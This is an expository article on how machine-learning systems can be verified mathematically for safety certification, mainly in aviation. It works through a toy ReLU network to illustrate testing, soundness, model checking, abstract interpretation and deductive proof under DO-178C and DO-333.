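# Provability beyond deductive proof: model checking, abstract interpretation and other mathematical ways to verify machine-learning systems

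## What certification asks of a learned system, and what provability means

In safety-critical engineering, provability is the extent to which mathematical methods can guarantee properties of a system. In a deductive proof, someone derives the property step by step from a description of the system. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. In abstract interpretation, a program calculates with sets of values large enough to contain everything the system could do. Engineers developed these methods for ordinary software and hardware, and researchers have since adapted them to neural networks.

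This broad use of the word follows *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The workgroup included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms, along with academic statisticians and computer scientists. They wanted to identify the obstacles to using machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars, where someone has to vouch for a system's safety before it enters service.

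### Certification in outline

Certification is a judgement that the evidence about a system is good enough. The manufacturer normally assembles the evidence, and a public authority usually judges it. Delseny and colleagues describe the goal of certification as confidence, based on structured evidence, that the system can perform its intended function correctly and safely. They use "certification" broadly, so the judge need not be an external body.

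Certification is particularly detailed in civil aviation. Regulations set the objectives, and industry standards such as DO-178C, which covers airborne software, describe how to reach them. Authorities recognise DO-178C as a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a system meets a requirement. Before choosing an architecture, engineers list what the aircraft must do, consider what would happen if each function failed, and grade the consequences from "no safety effect" up to "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the development process has to be, from level E up to level A. On a large transport aircraft, no single failure may cause the loss of a function such as flight control, and the rate of loss may not exceed one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this rate by flying one aircraft.

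Most current standards are process-based, meaning that a manufacturer produces much of the evidence by completing the prescribed development steps. An alternative is to demonstrate directly that the product has certain properties. The US Federal Aviation Administration began work on this approach in 2016 and settled on three very general properties, roughly that the intended function is the right one, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. The two approaches can be combined, and mathematical guarantees could then change the amount of work as well as its quality. Delseny and colleagues suggest that if formal proof can fully establish the top-level requirements at the end of development, an authority might accept less evidence about the steps in between.

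### Why passing tests leaves a gap

Test campaigns and expert reviews have traditionally supplied most of the evidence about avionics software. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) say that these account for more than half of the software's development cost and scale badly. They are also incomplete, and more spending does not fix this. A passing test shows only that the system produced the expected output for one input, so any conclusion about other inputs is an inference.

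The inference is often good for ordinary software. If a program contains the instruction "when altitude is below 1,000 feet, sound the alarm", it treats 400 feet and 700 feet alike, so one test can stand for every altitude below 1,000 feet. Testers call such a group of inputs an equivalence class. The inference is only as good as the tester's reasons for thinking that the program treats all inputs in the class alike.

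A very small neural network shows what happens without such reasons. A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and then applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights and constants. In a ReLU network the simple function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The example network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and an output y that adds them up:

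y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the second unit outputs −x and the first outputs zero. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x.

A property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. "For every x from −1 to 1, y ≤ 1" is a property of this network, and it is true. "For every x from −1 to 1, y ≤ 0.9" is also a property, and it is false. Suppose a tester who does not know this checks the false one at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5:

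| Input x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Output y | Is y ≤ 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.95 (not tried) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | no |

All three tests pass, yet the property fails for every x above 0.9 or below −0.9, a tenth of the range. Testing 44 random inputs would bring the chance of missing this failure below 1%, but the number needed grows as the failing region shrinks. The property y ≤ 0.9999, which is also false, needs about 46,000 inputs for the same chance. The property y < 1 fails only at the two end points, which random sampling would almost never hit.

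An experienced tester would have tried the ends of the range first. That works because anyone can see what this network computes, but in a network with millions of weights, nobody can tell by looking where the output is highest.

### Why learned systems widen the gap

Part of the trouble is that the weights cannot be traced to requirements. DO-178C calls for a trace from each requirement down to the code that implements it, and from the code back up. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that this trace breaks off in a learned system, because training produces the weights and no requirements document specifies them. In the example, the second unit multiplies x by −1, and no requirement explains the −1. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made the point more mildly in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing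 that engineers may find it hard to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, as they do in conventional development.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes further and holds that a neural network violates the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. This seems too strong for the systems considered here. The DEEL workgroup considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, and EASA's March 2024 guidance on machine learning likewise covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval. Training involves chance, but a frozen network computes a fixed function, apart from any variation the hardware introduces. Mathematical verification depends on having such a function to reason about.

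Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. For ordinary software, testers measure the share of instructions, decisions or paths that their tests exercise. In a neural network almost every input runs the same code, so full coverage takes little effort and, as Delseny and colleagues note, is little evidence of correctness. They also describe a proposed replacement, neuron coverage, which comes from a testing tool called DeepXplore and counts how many units the tests activate to a significant degree. Neuron coverage is more informative than code coverage, but the three tests above achieve full coverage by either measure without revealing that the property is false. They take both sides of each max and activate both hidden units at a level of 0.5, which is enough for full neuron coverage if the activation threshold is below 0.5.

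The number of possible inputs also limits testing. A computer that stores x in the common 32-bit format can represent about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1. It could test them all, which would settle the example. Two such inputs have about 4.5 × 10^18 combinations, which would take about 144 years to test at a billion tests a second. A camera image has many thousands of inputs. Delseny and colleagues write that testing reaches only an "infinitesimal part" of such a space, whatever the effort. Equivalence classes would help enormously, but it is unclear how to define them for neural networks.

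Each test input, however well chosen, also needs a known right answer. Massive testing needs an automatic source of these answers, which testers call an oracle. For a network that recognises stop signs, the obvious oracle is another learned system. Simulation avoids the need for one, since whoever generates an image of a stop sign knows what is in it, but the simulated images may not resemble real ones closely enough.

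In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept supervised-learning components, whose models learn from labelled examples, only below the two strictest assurance levels, because some of its harder objectives had no means of compliance yet at those levels. EASA published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026, and took comments on the third issue until August. The third issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

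### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee can only cover a specific property of a network, not its "safety" in general. Such a property usually consists of a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs.

The range should match the conditions in which the system will work, which engineers call the operational design domain. In aviation, EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for the more detailed description of what the learned component will meet, including cases where the limits on one quantity depend on the value of another. For the example network, the domain is the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1.2 the output is 1.2, which does not contradict the property y ≤ 1 because the property concerns only inputs inside the interval.

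Real domains are much harder to define. EASA's guidance calls for evidence that the developer has covered the domain completely, but *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds no standard engineering method for producing that evidence when the inputs have many dimensions. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the existing guidance also leaves open how to measure completeness. A mathematical guarantee can cover every input in a stated range, but someone still has to specify the right range.

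The condition on the outputs can be harder still. A limit such as y ≤ 1 is easy to write down. For a pedestrian detector the natural condition would be that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one, and no one can say in mathematics which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Much research on verifying networks therefore concerns a property that avoids the question. Local robustness is the property that the output does not change, or changes little, for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. For a network f that assigns labels, it holds at the input x with distance δ when

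f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < δ

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are, for instance by the largest change to any one pixel. For numerical outputs, EASA uses a looser version under the name of model stability, in which the outputs may differ by less than some ε.

In the example network, moving x by less than 0.1 from any starting point moves y by less than 0.1. Suppose the system sounds an alarm when y exceeds 0.9. At x = 0.5, the decision is locally robust for δ = 0.1, because no input between 0.4 and 0.6 sets off the alarm. At x = 0.85, the decision is not locally robust, because x = 0.92 is less than 0.1 away and sets off the alarm.

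Interest in local robustness goes back largely to a 2014 discovery, which Delseny and colleagues recount. Szegedy and others found that they could change the label a network gave to a photograph by adding noise too faint for a person to see. A correct answer in testing on one image therefore did not guarantee a correct answer on an image that looked identical. Local robustness rules such cases out, but only around the chosen input and only for changes that the chosen distance counts as small. The analyst chooses that distance, and a good measure of similarity is very difficult to design in high dimensions. A locally robust network can also be wrong. For example, it may label a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit.

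### The definition of provability

Delseny and colleagues define the provability of a machine-learning algorithm as the extent to which a set of its properties "can be guaranteed *mathematically*". A larger set means a higher degree of provability. The guarantees may come from any field of mathematics, such as optimisation, mathematical logic or functional analysis.

The workgroup defines provability alongside testability, the extent to which testing can verify a set of properties. Both fall under verifiability, the ability to show that a system complies with its requirements. The two definitions are nearly identical except for the means of verification, so the workgroup's main distinction is between using mathematics and running the system on samples, and differences among kinds of mathematics are secondary. A footnote confirms that provability is "not strictly related to deductive *proof*"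 and covers any verification method with a mathematical basis, including abstract interpretation and model checking.

Logicians use "provability" for something narrower, which is better called derivability. A statement is derivable in a formal system when a finite series of steps, each following the system's rules, leads to it from the axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about provability in this sense. A single statement is either derivable from given axioms and rules or not, whereas provability in the DEEL sense is a property of an algorithm, comes in degrees, and depends partly on what current tools can do. A better verifier (a program that tries to establish or refute properties) can raise a network's provability without changing the network.

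The white paper also divides guarantees by when they arise. Under *a priori* provability, the designer turns the desired property into a constraint on the model before training. The proof must then show that any model obeying the constraint has the property and that this model obeys it. If the designer of the example network added a last step that replaces any output above 1 by 1, then y ≤ 1 would hold whatever weights training produced. Under *a posteriori* provability, a verifier examines the trained network and tries to prove the property for that network alone. Delseny and colleagues would have engineers consider built-in properties as early as the description of how the system will operate, and verify the trained model at the detailed design stage.

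Neither kind covers everything a certification authority wants to know. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review which found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and constraints on the architecture each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. The DEEL footnote allows any method with "a mathematical basis" but does not define the phrase. Statistical testing also rests on mathematics, so the phrase needs a stricter reading to distinguish provability from testability.

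## What makes a verification method mathematically grounded

Civil aviation has had a stricter definition of a formal method since 2011, although only for ordinary software. A formal method is a formal analysis carried out on a formal model, and an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Brown, Delseny and colleagues explained this definition in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while they were helping to draft the industry's guidance. The definition allows any kind of mathematics but sets four conditions, which concern the model, the cases the analysis covers, its soundness and the assumptions behind it.

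### The four conditions

A formal model is a description of a system whose syntax and meaning are defined mathematically and unambiguously. The syntax determines which expressions are allowed, and the semantics determine what each one means. The formula y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) from the example network qualifies once we specify whether the arithmetic uses real numbers or the rounded numbers of a 32-bit computer. A diagram of boxes and arrows does not qualify if one engineer reads an arrow as "happens next" and another reads it as "sends data to". Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, calls such notations "formalized" rather than formal, because they look precise but have no strict meaning.

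A trained network meets this condition more easily than most software, since its weights and a few arithmetic rules define it entirely. The property to be verified must also be stated formally, which is harder. Brown and colleagues propose that reviewers compare each formal statement with the original requirement and confirm that it is conservative, meaning that any system that satisfies the formal statement also satisfies the requirement. They concede that this may be hard when the two are far apart in meaning, as they are for a pedestrian detector.

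The analysis must also cover every possible execution. Rushby gives the example of a program that calculates whole-number square roots. For every integer x with 0 ≤ x < 2^16, it produces an integer y such that y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². A proof by mathematical induction can cover all 65,536 inputs without running the program. Brown and colleagues point out that requirements containing "always" or "never" generally need this kind of analysis, because no finite set of tests can establish them.

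When software is tested, an authority has to ask whether the tests exercised enough of the code. It does not need to ask this when an analysis covers all inputs, but even an exhaustive check of the written requirements will not reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes four checks that aviation uses instead of code coverage. Engineers must show that they have fully verified each requirement, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that no output depends on data it should not, and that no code lacks a requirement. It is hard to see how the last check would work for a trained network, whose weights do not trace to any requirement.

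Soundness is a property of a method rather than of a single result. If a program answers "true" to every question and someone asks it only about true properties, all of its answers are correct, but the method is unsound because it would give the same answer about a false property. This is why the definition uses "may be false" rather than "is false". Brown and colleagues make soundness part of the definition of formal analysis but later remark that not all formal methods are sound, which is not quite consistent. In practice the two statements have the same effect, since an applicant who wants credit for an analysis must justify the soundness of its method.

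Finally, the applicant must describe and justify every assumption. Typical assumptions concern the target computer or the range of values that a sensor can deliver. In the example network, the proof that y ≤ 1 assumes inputs from −1 to 1, so it is of no use if the sensor can deliver values outside that range. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every property then holds trivially. If an engineer mistakenly assumes both x > 1 and x < 0, no input satisfies both, and a tool could prove y ≤ 0.9 or y ≤ −7. *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), a set of slides by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, lists checking for false hypotheses among the aims of the aviation guidance.

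### Why completeness is not a condition

A verifier is complete if, given enough time and memory, it decides every question it accepts. Aviation does not require completeness, so a sound method may return "true", produce a counterexample, or fail to decide.

A simple calculation with ranges shows how a method can be sound but incomplete. When x lies between −1 and 1, each hidden unit of the example network outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper limit is twice the real maximum because the calculation does not account for the two units never being active together.

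| Property, for every x from −1 to 1 | In fact | Result of the range calculation |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2 | true | proved |
| y ≤ 1 | true | undecided |
| y ≤ 0.9 | false | undecided |

If a tool reports each undecided property as a possible violation, its report about y ≤ 1 is a false alarm, but its report about y ≤ 0.9 identifies a real violation. The calculation cannot distinguish the two cases. It is still sound, because soundness requires only that it never show a false property to be true.

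One reason not to demand completeness is that it is impossible for programs in general. Cousot (2010), in slides for an aerospace conference, states that any automatic method of program verification will fail on infinitely many programs, a limit that goes back to Gödel. The slides list three ways to work within this limit: ask a person to help with the proof, consider only systems that are finite and small enough, or approximate soundly. These correspond to deductive methods, model checking and abstract interpretation. The limit does not apply to every class of system. A ReLU network with exact arithmetic and a bounded range of inputs consists of finitely many linear pieces (the example has two), so a verifier can in principle settle any question of the form "is y always at most c?", though it may run out of time.

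The other reason is that the two kinds of failure have very different consequences. If a method wrongly reports a property as true, the certification file contains a false statement that nobody has reason to re-examine. If it fails to decide, the engineers know there is a gap and can try another method, simplify the design or fall back on tests. This costs money, and it can cost so much that the method is useless. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound but useless. But an authority reviewing the evidence needs to know whether the positive answers are reliable, and the proportion of questions the tool can answer is mainly the manufacturer's problem.

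Moy and Ledinot describe a case where this reasoning limits the use of formal analysis. Engineers must show that a program contains no code without a requirement, including code that can never run. Any practical tool for finding such code will miss some of it, so its report that none remains would be unsound. The aviation guidance therefore assigns this task to human review or non-formal analysis.

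### How aviation arrived at the criterion

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, appeared in 1992 with formal methods in a section on "alternative methods". Its committee had left these methods out of the main text because of "inadequate maturity" or limited applicability to airborne software. A manufacturer could use them, but had to explain in its certification plan how the method would affect development, give a rationale showing that the system would still meet its safety objectives, and obtain the authority's agreement. The committee also had a looser idea of a formal method than the 2010 definition. The lowest of its three degrees of rigour was a formal specification with no proofs. Under the 2010 definition, a specification that nobody analyses is only a formal model, not a formal method.

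Rushby's report, sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, followed in December 1993. Rushby wrote it mainly for certification staff who were new to formal methods. It describes these methods as a way to predict the properties of a computer system from a mathematical model "by a process akin to calculation", much as aerodynamicists calculate lift before anyone builds a wing. Rushby advises readers to read "proof" as "logical calculation", since "proof" suggests complete certainty. A logical calculation can go wrong through a slip in the working, a specification that does not match the world, or a mistaken requirement. Most of the report concerns deduction from axioms, but Rushby also counts state exploration as a formal method, in which a program examines every behaviour of a finite system by "cleverly-implemented brute force".

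*Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) credits faster computers and better automation with making model checking and abstract interpretation attractive for avionics in the years after Rushby wrote. A joint American and European committee began revising DO-178B in 2005 and finished in 2011, three years later than planned. Duncan Brown of Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired its subgroup on formal methods, which included Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins (*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, 2011). The subgroup could point to standards in other industries that already recognised formal methods.

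The result was the *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, usually known as DO-333. RTCA, the American body that issues the DO-178 series, published it on 13 December 2011. It defines a formal method as the 2010 paper does and sorts the analyses into three categories: model checking, abstract interpretation, and deductive methods such as theorem proving. Formal methods were no longer an "alternate method", as Cofer puts it. An applicant could now use them for a few objectives or as the main source of evidence for many.

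Delseny co-authored the 2010 paper and is the first author of the DEEL white paper, whose footnote on provability lists the same three approaches. The workgroup probably took its broad definition from aviation's established practice for software, though it extended the mathematics. RTCA describes the basis of formal methods as formal logic, discrete mathematics and computer-readable languages, while the DEEL definition also includes optimisation and functional analysis, which better suit a network's continuous arithmetic.

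Official acceptance did not lead to rapid use. Moy, who managed a commercial verification product and had an incentive to report successes, wrote in February 2017 that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. The main obstacle was that manufacturers and authorities had no general consensus on how to apply it.

### The three categories on real avionics

In 2012 NASA's Langley Research Center, anticipating the need for worked examples, commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce some. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies* contains three studies of one dual-channel flight guidance system, which calculates the steering commands an aircraft needs to follow its chosen path. The engineers applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to different aspects of the system. Each study shows what evidence the technique yields and how an applicant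 could use it to meet the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. NASA says the studies are not a complete certification effort. They support the view that all three techniques can produce evidence in the form an authority expects, but leave open how much of a whole aircraft programme could rely on it.

These objectives concern the steps of development. Engineers derive high-level requirements from the needs of the system, then low-level requirements, then source code, and then the executable program. At each step, they must show that the new product complies with the previous one.

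Airbus has used deductive proof to check source code against low-level requirements. Engineers write down what each C function may assume and what it must deliver, and a theorem prover tries to show that the code complies. According to Moy and Ledinot, this "unit proof" replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M, and reduced the overall effort. Airbus began under the old rules, so it had to negotiate with the authorities to use unit proof as an alternative method. It still tests the integrated software, because the high-level requirements are in ordinary language.

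Rockwell Collins applied model checking one step earlier, to software that manages the windows on cockpit displays. The software's low-level requirements were graphical models, and engineers translated the high-level requirements from English into a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They checked 563 properties and found 98 errors. The largest of the five subsystems had about 1.5 × 10^37 possible states, far too many to test individually. Cofer assesses the project against each condition. The temporal logic had a published definition, and the translation process supplied one for the graphical models. Published work had established the soundness of the algorithms, the engineers justified their assumptions, and independent reviewers compared the logical formulas with the English. The guarantee covered only the models; a program generated the source code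 from them, and engineers tested that code conventionally.

Engineers at Dassault Aviation checked whether flight control software stays within safe limits when its inputs are abnormal. They had a few hundred assertions to check, mostly about ranges of values, on software units of roughly 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive tools proved the rest. The work was experimental and supplemented an analysis previously done by hand. It shows that an applicant can combine categories of methods, since a property proved by one sound method can serve as an assumption for another.

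None of these projects eliminated testing. Brown and colleagues expected it to remain mandatory and the primary means of verifying the executable program. Aviation requires software that generates evidence to be formally qualified, but formal-methods tools had rarely gone through that process. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a further study, from 2014 to 2016, of whether they could.

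### Five borderline cases

The criterion is easy to apply to the tools it was written to cover. Applying it to methods near the boundary is more informative, because there a technique's name is a poor guide to what it guarantees.

A function with a single 8-bit input has only 256 possible inputs, so an engineer can run it on all of them and compare each output with a precise specification. This testing covers every case and will not pass a function that violates the specification, so it meets the criterion, provided that the output depends only on the input. If the function also stores one byte from its previous call, there are 65,536 combinations, and the 256 runs cover at most one in 256 of them. If the assumption is justified, the engineer has a guarantee for every input to that executable program on that computer. This guarantee is in one respect stronger than a proof about source code,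 because it does not depend on the compiler.

A million random simulations without a failure do not meet the criterion, because they leave cases unexamined and so cannot establish that the system never fails. They support only a statement about probability. If each simulation is an independent draw from the conditions of actual use, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three runs in a million would fail. A fault that affects one run in a million would have had about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the simulations. Rushby gives a related rule that after n hours without failure, and with no other grounds for confidence, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. If each simulation represented an hour of flight, a million of them would fall short of the billion-hour target for catastrophic failures by a factor of a thousand.

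Statistical testing gives a mathematically derived statement about probability, but a test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of approving a system whose failure rate is above the stated limit. The test is therefore unsound under aviation's definition, even when every calculation is correct.

Some bug-finders analyse a program, collect possible errors and hide the ones they rate as doubtful. Many developers prefer such a tool because they would otherwise spend days on false alarms. In the table above, however, the range calculation raises the same kind of warning about the true property y ≤ 1 and the false property y ≤ 0.9. A tool that hides such warnings will report neither, so the absence of a warning does not guarantee that a property holds. Moy and Ledinot state that DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. The remaining warnings can still be valuable, and one with a working counterexample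 refutes the property. If the underlying analysis is sound, the manufacturer can also recover the guarantee by restoring the hidden warnings and resolving every one.

A search limited to k steps is sound for the claim that a system does not fail within k steps, but not for the claim that it never fails. Suppose a controller adds one to an 8-bit counter in every cycle and fails when the counter passes 255 and returns to zero. Starting from zero, a search through every possible sequence of inputs for 100 cycles proves that no failure can occur in those cycles, but the controller fails at cycle 256. Such faults occur in practice. Rushby mentions a clock error in the Patriot missile system that appeared only after many hours of continuous operation. To claim that the system never fails, the engineer needs a further argument, for example that it always restarts before cycle 100 or that every state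 it can reach appears within the first 100 cycles. A network that turns one input into one output finishes in a fixed number of steps, so the limit does not matter unless the network's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do when it steers a vehicle.

The remaining case is a proof about a simplified model. A valid proof guarantees the property for the model, but whether the guarantee extends to the system depends on how the model was simplified. Suppose an engineer replaces the example network with the statement "y can be anything from 0 to 2". This is an over-approximation, since it includes everything the network can do and more, so a proof that the model never exceeds 2 also holds for the network. Now suppose the engineer drops the second hidden unit and analyses y = max(0, x). In this model y never exceeds 0.5 as long as x is at most 0.5, but that guarantee doesn't hold for the real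 network, which outputs 1 at x = −1.

Both models are formal, and both analyses are sound with respect to their models. They differ only in whether the model includes all the behaviour of the real network, and analysing the model cannot show whether it does. In aviation, the applicant has to justify the assumption that it does, just as Airbus examines the compiler's output before applying a proof about source code to the program that flies.

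## Deductive proof

A deductive proof derives a theorem from axioms in a finite series of steps, each following a fixed rule. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so a reader can check a proof line by line without understanding its subject. The proof establishes the theorem for a particular system only if the axioms are true of that system.

For the example network, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x from −1 to 1, the range calculation could not establish that y ≤ 1, but a proof by cases can.

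- Suppose x ≥ 0. Then max(0, x) = x. Since −x ≤ 0, max(0, −x) = 0. So y = x, which is at most 1.
- Suppose x < 0. Then max(0, x) = 0 and max(0, −x) = −x. So y = −x, which is at most 1 because x is at least −1.

Every number is either negative or not, so the two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range and prove that y ≤ 1 for each of them. The proof succeeds where the range calculation failed because each case specifies which of the two units is inactive.

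### Proofs about programs

A program changes the values of its variables as it runs, so a proof about it has to specify when each statement holds. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a statement to every connection in a program's flowchart. For each command, the prover must show that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be true. It follows by induction that if the statement at the start of the program is true, the statement at the end will be true whenever the program finishes. At a branch, the prover assumes the test is true on one side and false on the other, as the proof above does with x ≥ 0.

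Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), adapted this to program text with the notation P {S} R. It means that if P is true before the program S runs, and S finishes, then R is true afterwards. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. For the example network:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 { y := max(0, x) + max(0, −x) } y ≤ 1

Hoare's axiom for assignments reduces this to ordinary mathematics. We replace y in the postcondition with the formula assigned to it and show that the result follows from the precondition, as the proof by cases does.

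Loops need more thought, because nobody knows in advance how many times they will run. Hoare's rule is:

If (P and B) {S} P, then P {while B do S} (P and not B)

Here P is a loop invariant, a statement that each pass through the loop leaves true. If it is true at the start, it is still true at the end, when the test B must be false. Hoare's example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. With a for the number to divide and b for the divisor, the program is:

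r := a; q := 0; while b ≤ r do (r := r − b; q := q + 1)

The invariant is a = r + b × q. It holds at the start, because a = a + b × 0. A pass through the loop preserves it, because (r − b) + b × (q + 1) = r + b × q. When the loop stops, b ≤ r is false, so r is smaller than b and is the remainder. Dividing 17 by 5 gives:

| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
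| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

Unlike the table, which covers one division, the proof covers all of them. But it does not show that the loop ever stops. If b is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, and the theorem still holds because the program never produces a wrong result. To prove that a program finishes, Floyd looked for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. When b is at least 1, r is such a quantity.

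Hoare's fully formal version of this proof takes twelve lines. Writing them is routine once someone has the invariant, but the rule does not supply one. The invariant expresses why the algorithm works, and a person who knows that reason usually has to write the invariant.

### Finding proofs and checking them

Modern tools automate much of the routine work. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The tool then generates the mathematical statements that must be true for the code to satisfy these annotations, and an automatic solver tries to prove those statements. Urban and Miné cite a report from avionics in which the solver proved 95% of the statements and engineers helped with the rest. The programming language Dafny has this kind of verification built in.

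For harder theorems, people use interactive proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. The user types commands called tactics, which build pieces of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. If the kernel is correct, it will not accept a false theorem, even if other parts of the assistant have bugs. Some automatic verifiers similarly produce certificates for a separate program to check.

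Checking a proof is mechanical because the kernel only has to confirm that each step matches a rule. Finding a proof requires a search, and with ten plausible choices at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences, though checking any one of them takes only 30 comparisons. Often someone also has to invent an intermediate statement before the proof can continue. In the expressive logics that proof assistants use, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

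This made large proofs very laborious. The best-known example in software is CompCert, a C compiler with a Coq proof that compiled programs behave as their source code does, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. Urban and Miné point out that CompCert takes no effort to use, although building it took a massive effort.

### What a program proof is worth

In the 1970s and 1980s computer scientists argued bitterly over whether such proofs should convince anyone. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read, restated, generalised and used the proof, not by following a long chain of formal steps. Without this scrutiny, errors can survive for years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

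They argued that a program verification gets no such scrutiny because it is long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and receives 20,000 lines of verification and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the 20,000 lines, so people would have to take them on faith. They added that real specifications are enormous and keep changing, and that a verification might not hold for a program that differs by a single line.

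Leslie Lamport answered them that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that they had made some excellent observations but drawn wrong conclusions. In his view, they had offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a fantasy that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

Thirty years later, the argument about unread proofs looked weaker. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accepted that proof is a social activity but noted that computers are very good at checking whether a text follows formal rules. They repeated W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison with compilers, whose machine code nobody reads either. Human scrutiny also has limits. Referees worked for three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and concluded that they believed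 it but could not check it thoroughly. Kempe's error arguably also supports the case for mechanical checking, since a checker should have rejected the faulty step. The four-colour theorem now has a machine-checked proof.

Another objection from the 1979 paper has held up better. Requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Maurer answered that a correctness proof has a formal and an informal part, and neither is valid without the other. People therefore still have to read the theorem and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

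The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that mathematics can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain. He concluded that verification could not guarantee how programs perform, even in theory.

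Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quickly refutes the literal claim of impossibility. If everything satisfies the specification, a single step of logic proves that any real program meets it, though such a specification is useless to an engineer. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), gives a better answer. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the computer, and whether the model fits the machine is an empirical question, as it is whenever people apply mathematics. Barwise thought the models used in program verification were better than most, since people understand quite well how computers work. Hoare had already made the proofs conditional on a machine that satisfies the axioms.

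Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's point counts only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a full proof of its functions, still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes to be correct, and whether its interface is what they intended. Fetzer's argument is also no reason to prefer another mathematical method, because model checking and abstract interpretation are also applied to models and so have the same gap between model and machine.

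### Why trained networks rarely have short proofs

The proof for the example network, which has two hidden units, needed two cases. Each unit in a ReLU network is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Many of these never occur, and many others don't matter for a given property, but showing this also takes work.

Proofs about ordinary programs avoid this explosion when one reason covers many cases, as the invariant of the division program does. The programmer had that reason in mind when writing the loop. Training only adjusts the weights until the network performs well on examples, which does not require a compact reason for the result. A particular network may have one, but there is little reason to expect it. De Millo et al. and Asperti et al. agree that some simple statements have no short formal proof.

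Properties that follow from the architecture are an exception. The example network's output is never negative, because it is a sum of two numbers that are never negative. This one-line proof works for any hidden-unit weights. But a bound such as y ≤ 1 depends on the weights, as do most properties engineers care about.

Deduction is more useful for the programs that train, check or surround a network, since people wrote these for reasons they can state. For example, a training program might end every update by resetting any weight above 1 to 1 and any weight below −1 to −1. If all weights lie between −1 and 1 at the start, they also do so after every update, which makes this property an invariant of the training loop. If the program trains only the two hidden weights of a network like the example, each hidden unit outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 2 for any training data. Because this theorem covers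 every network the program could produce, it is weak, and it would not show that a particular network is accurate.

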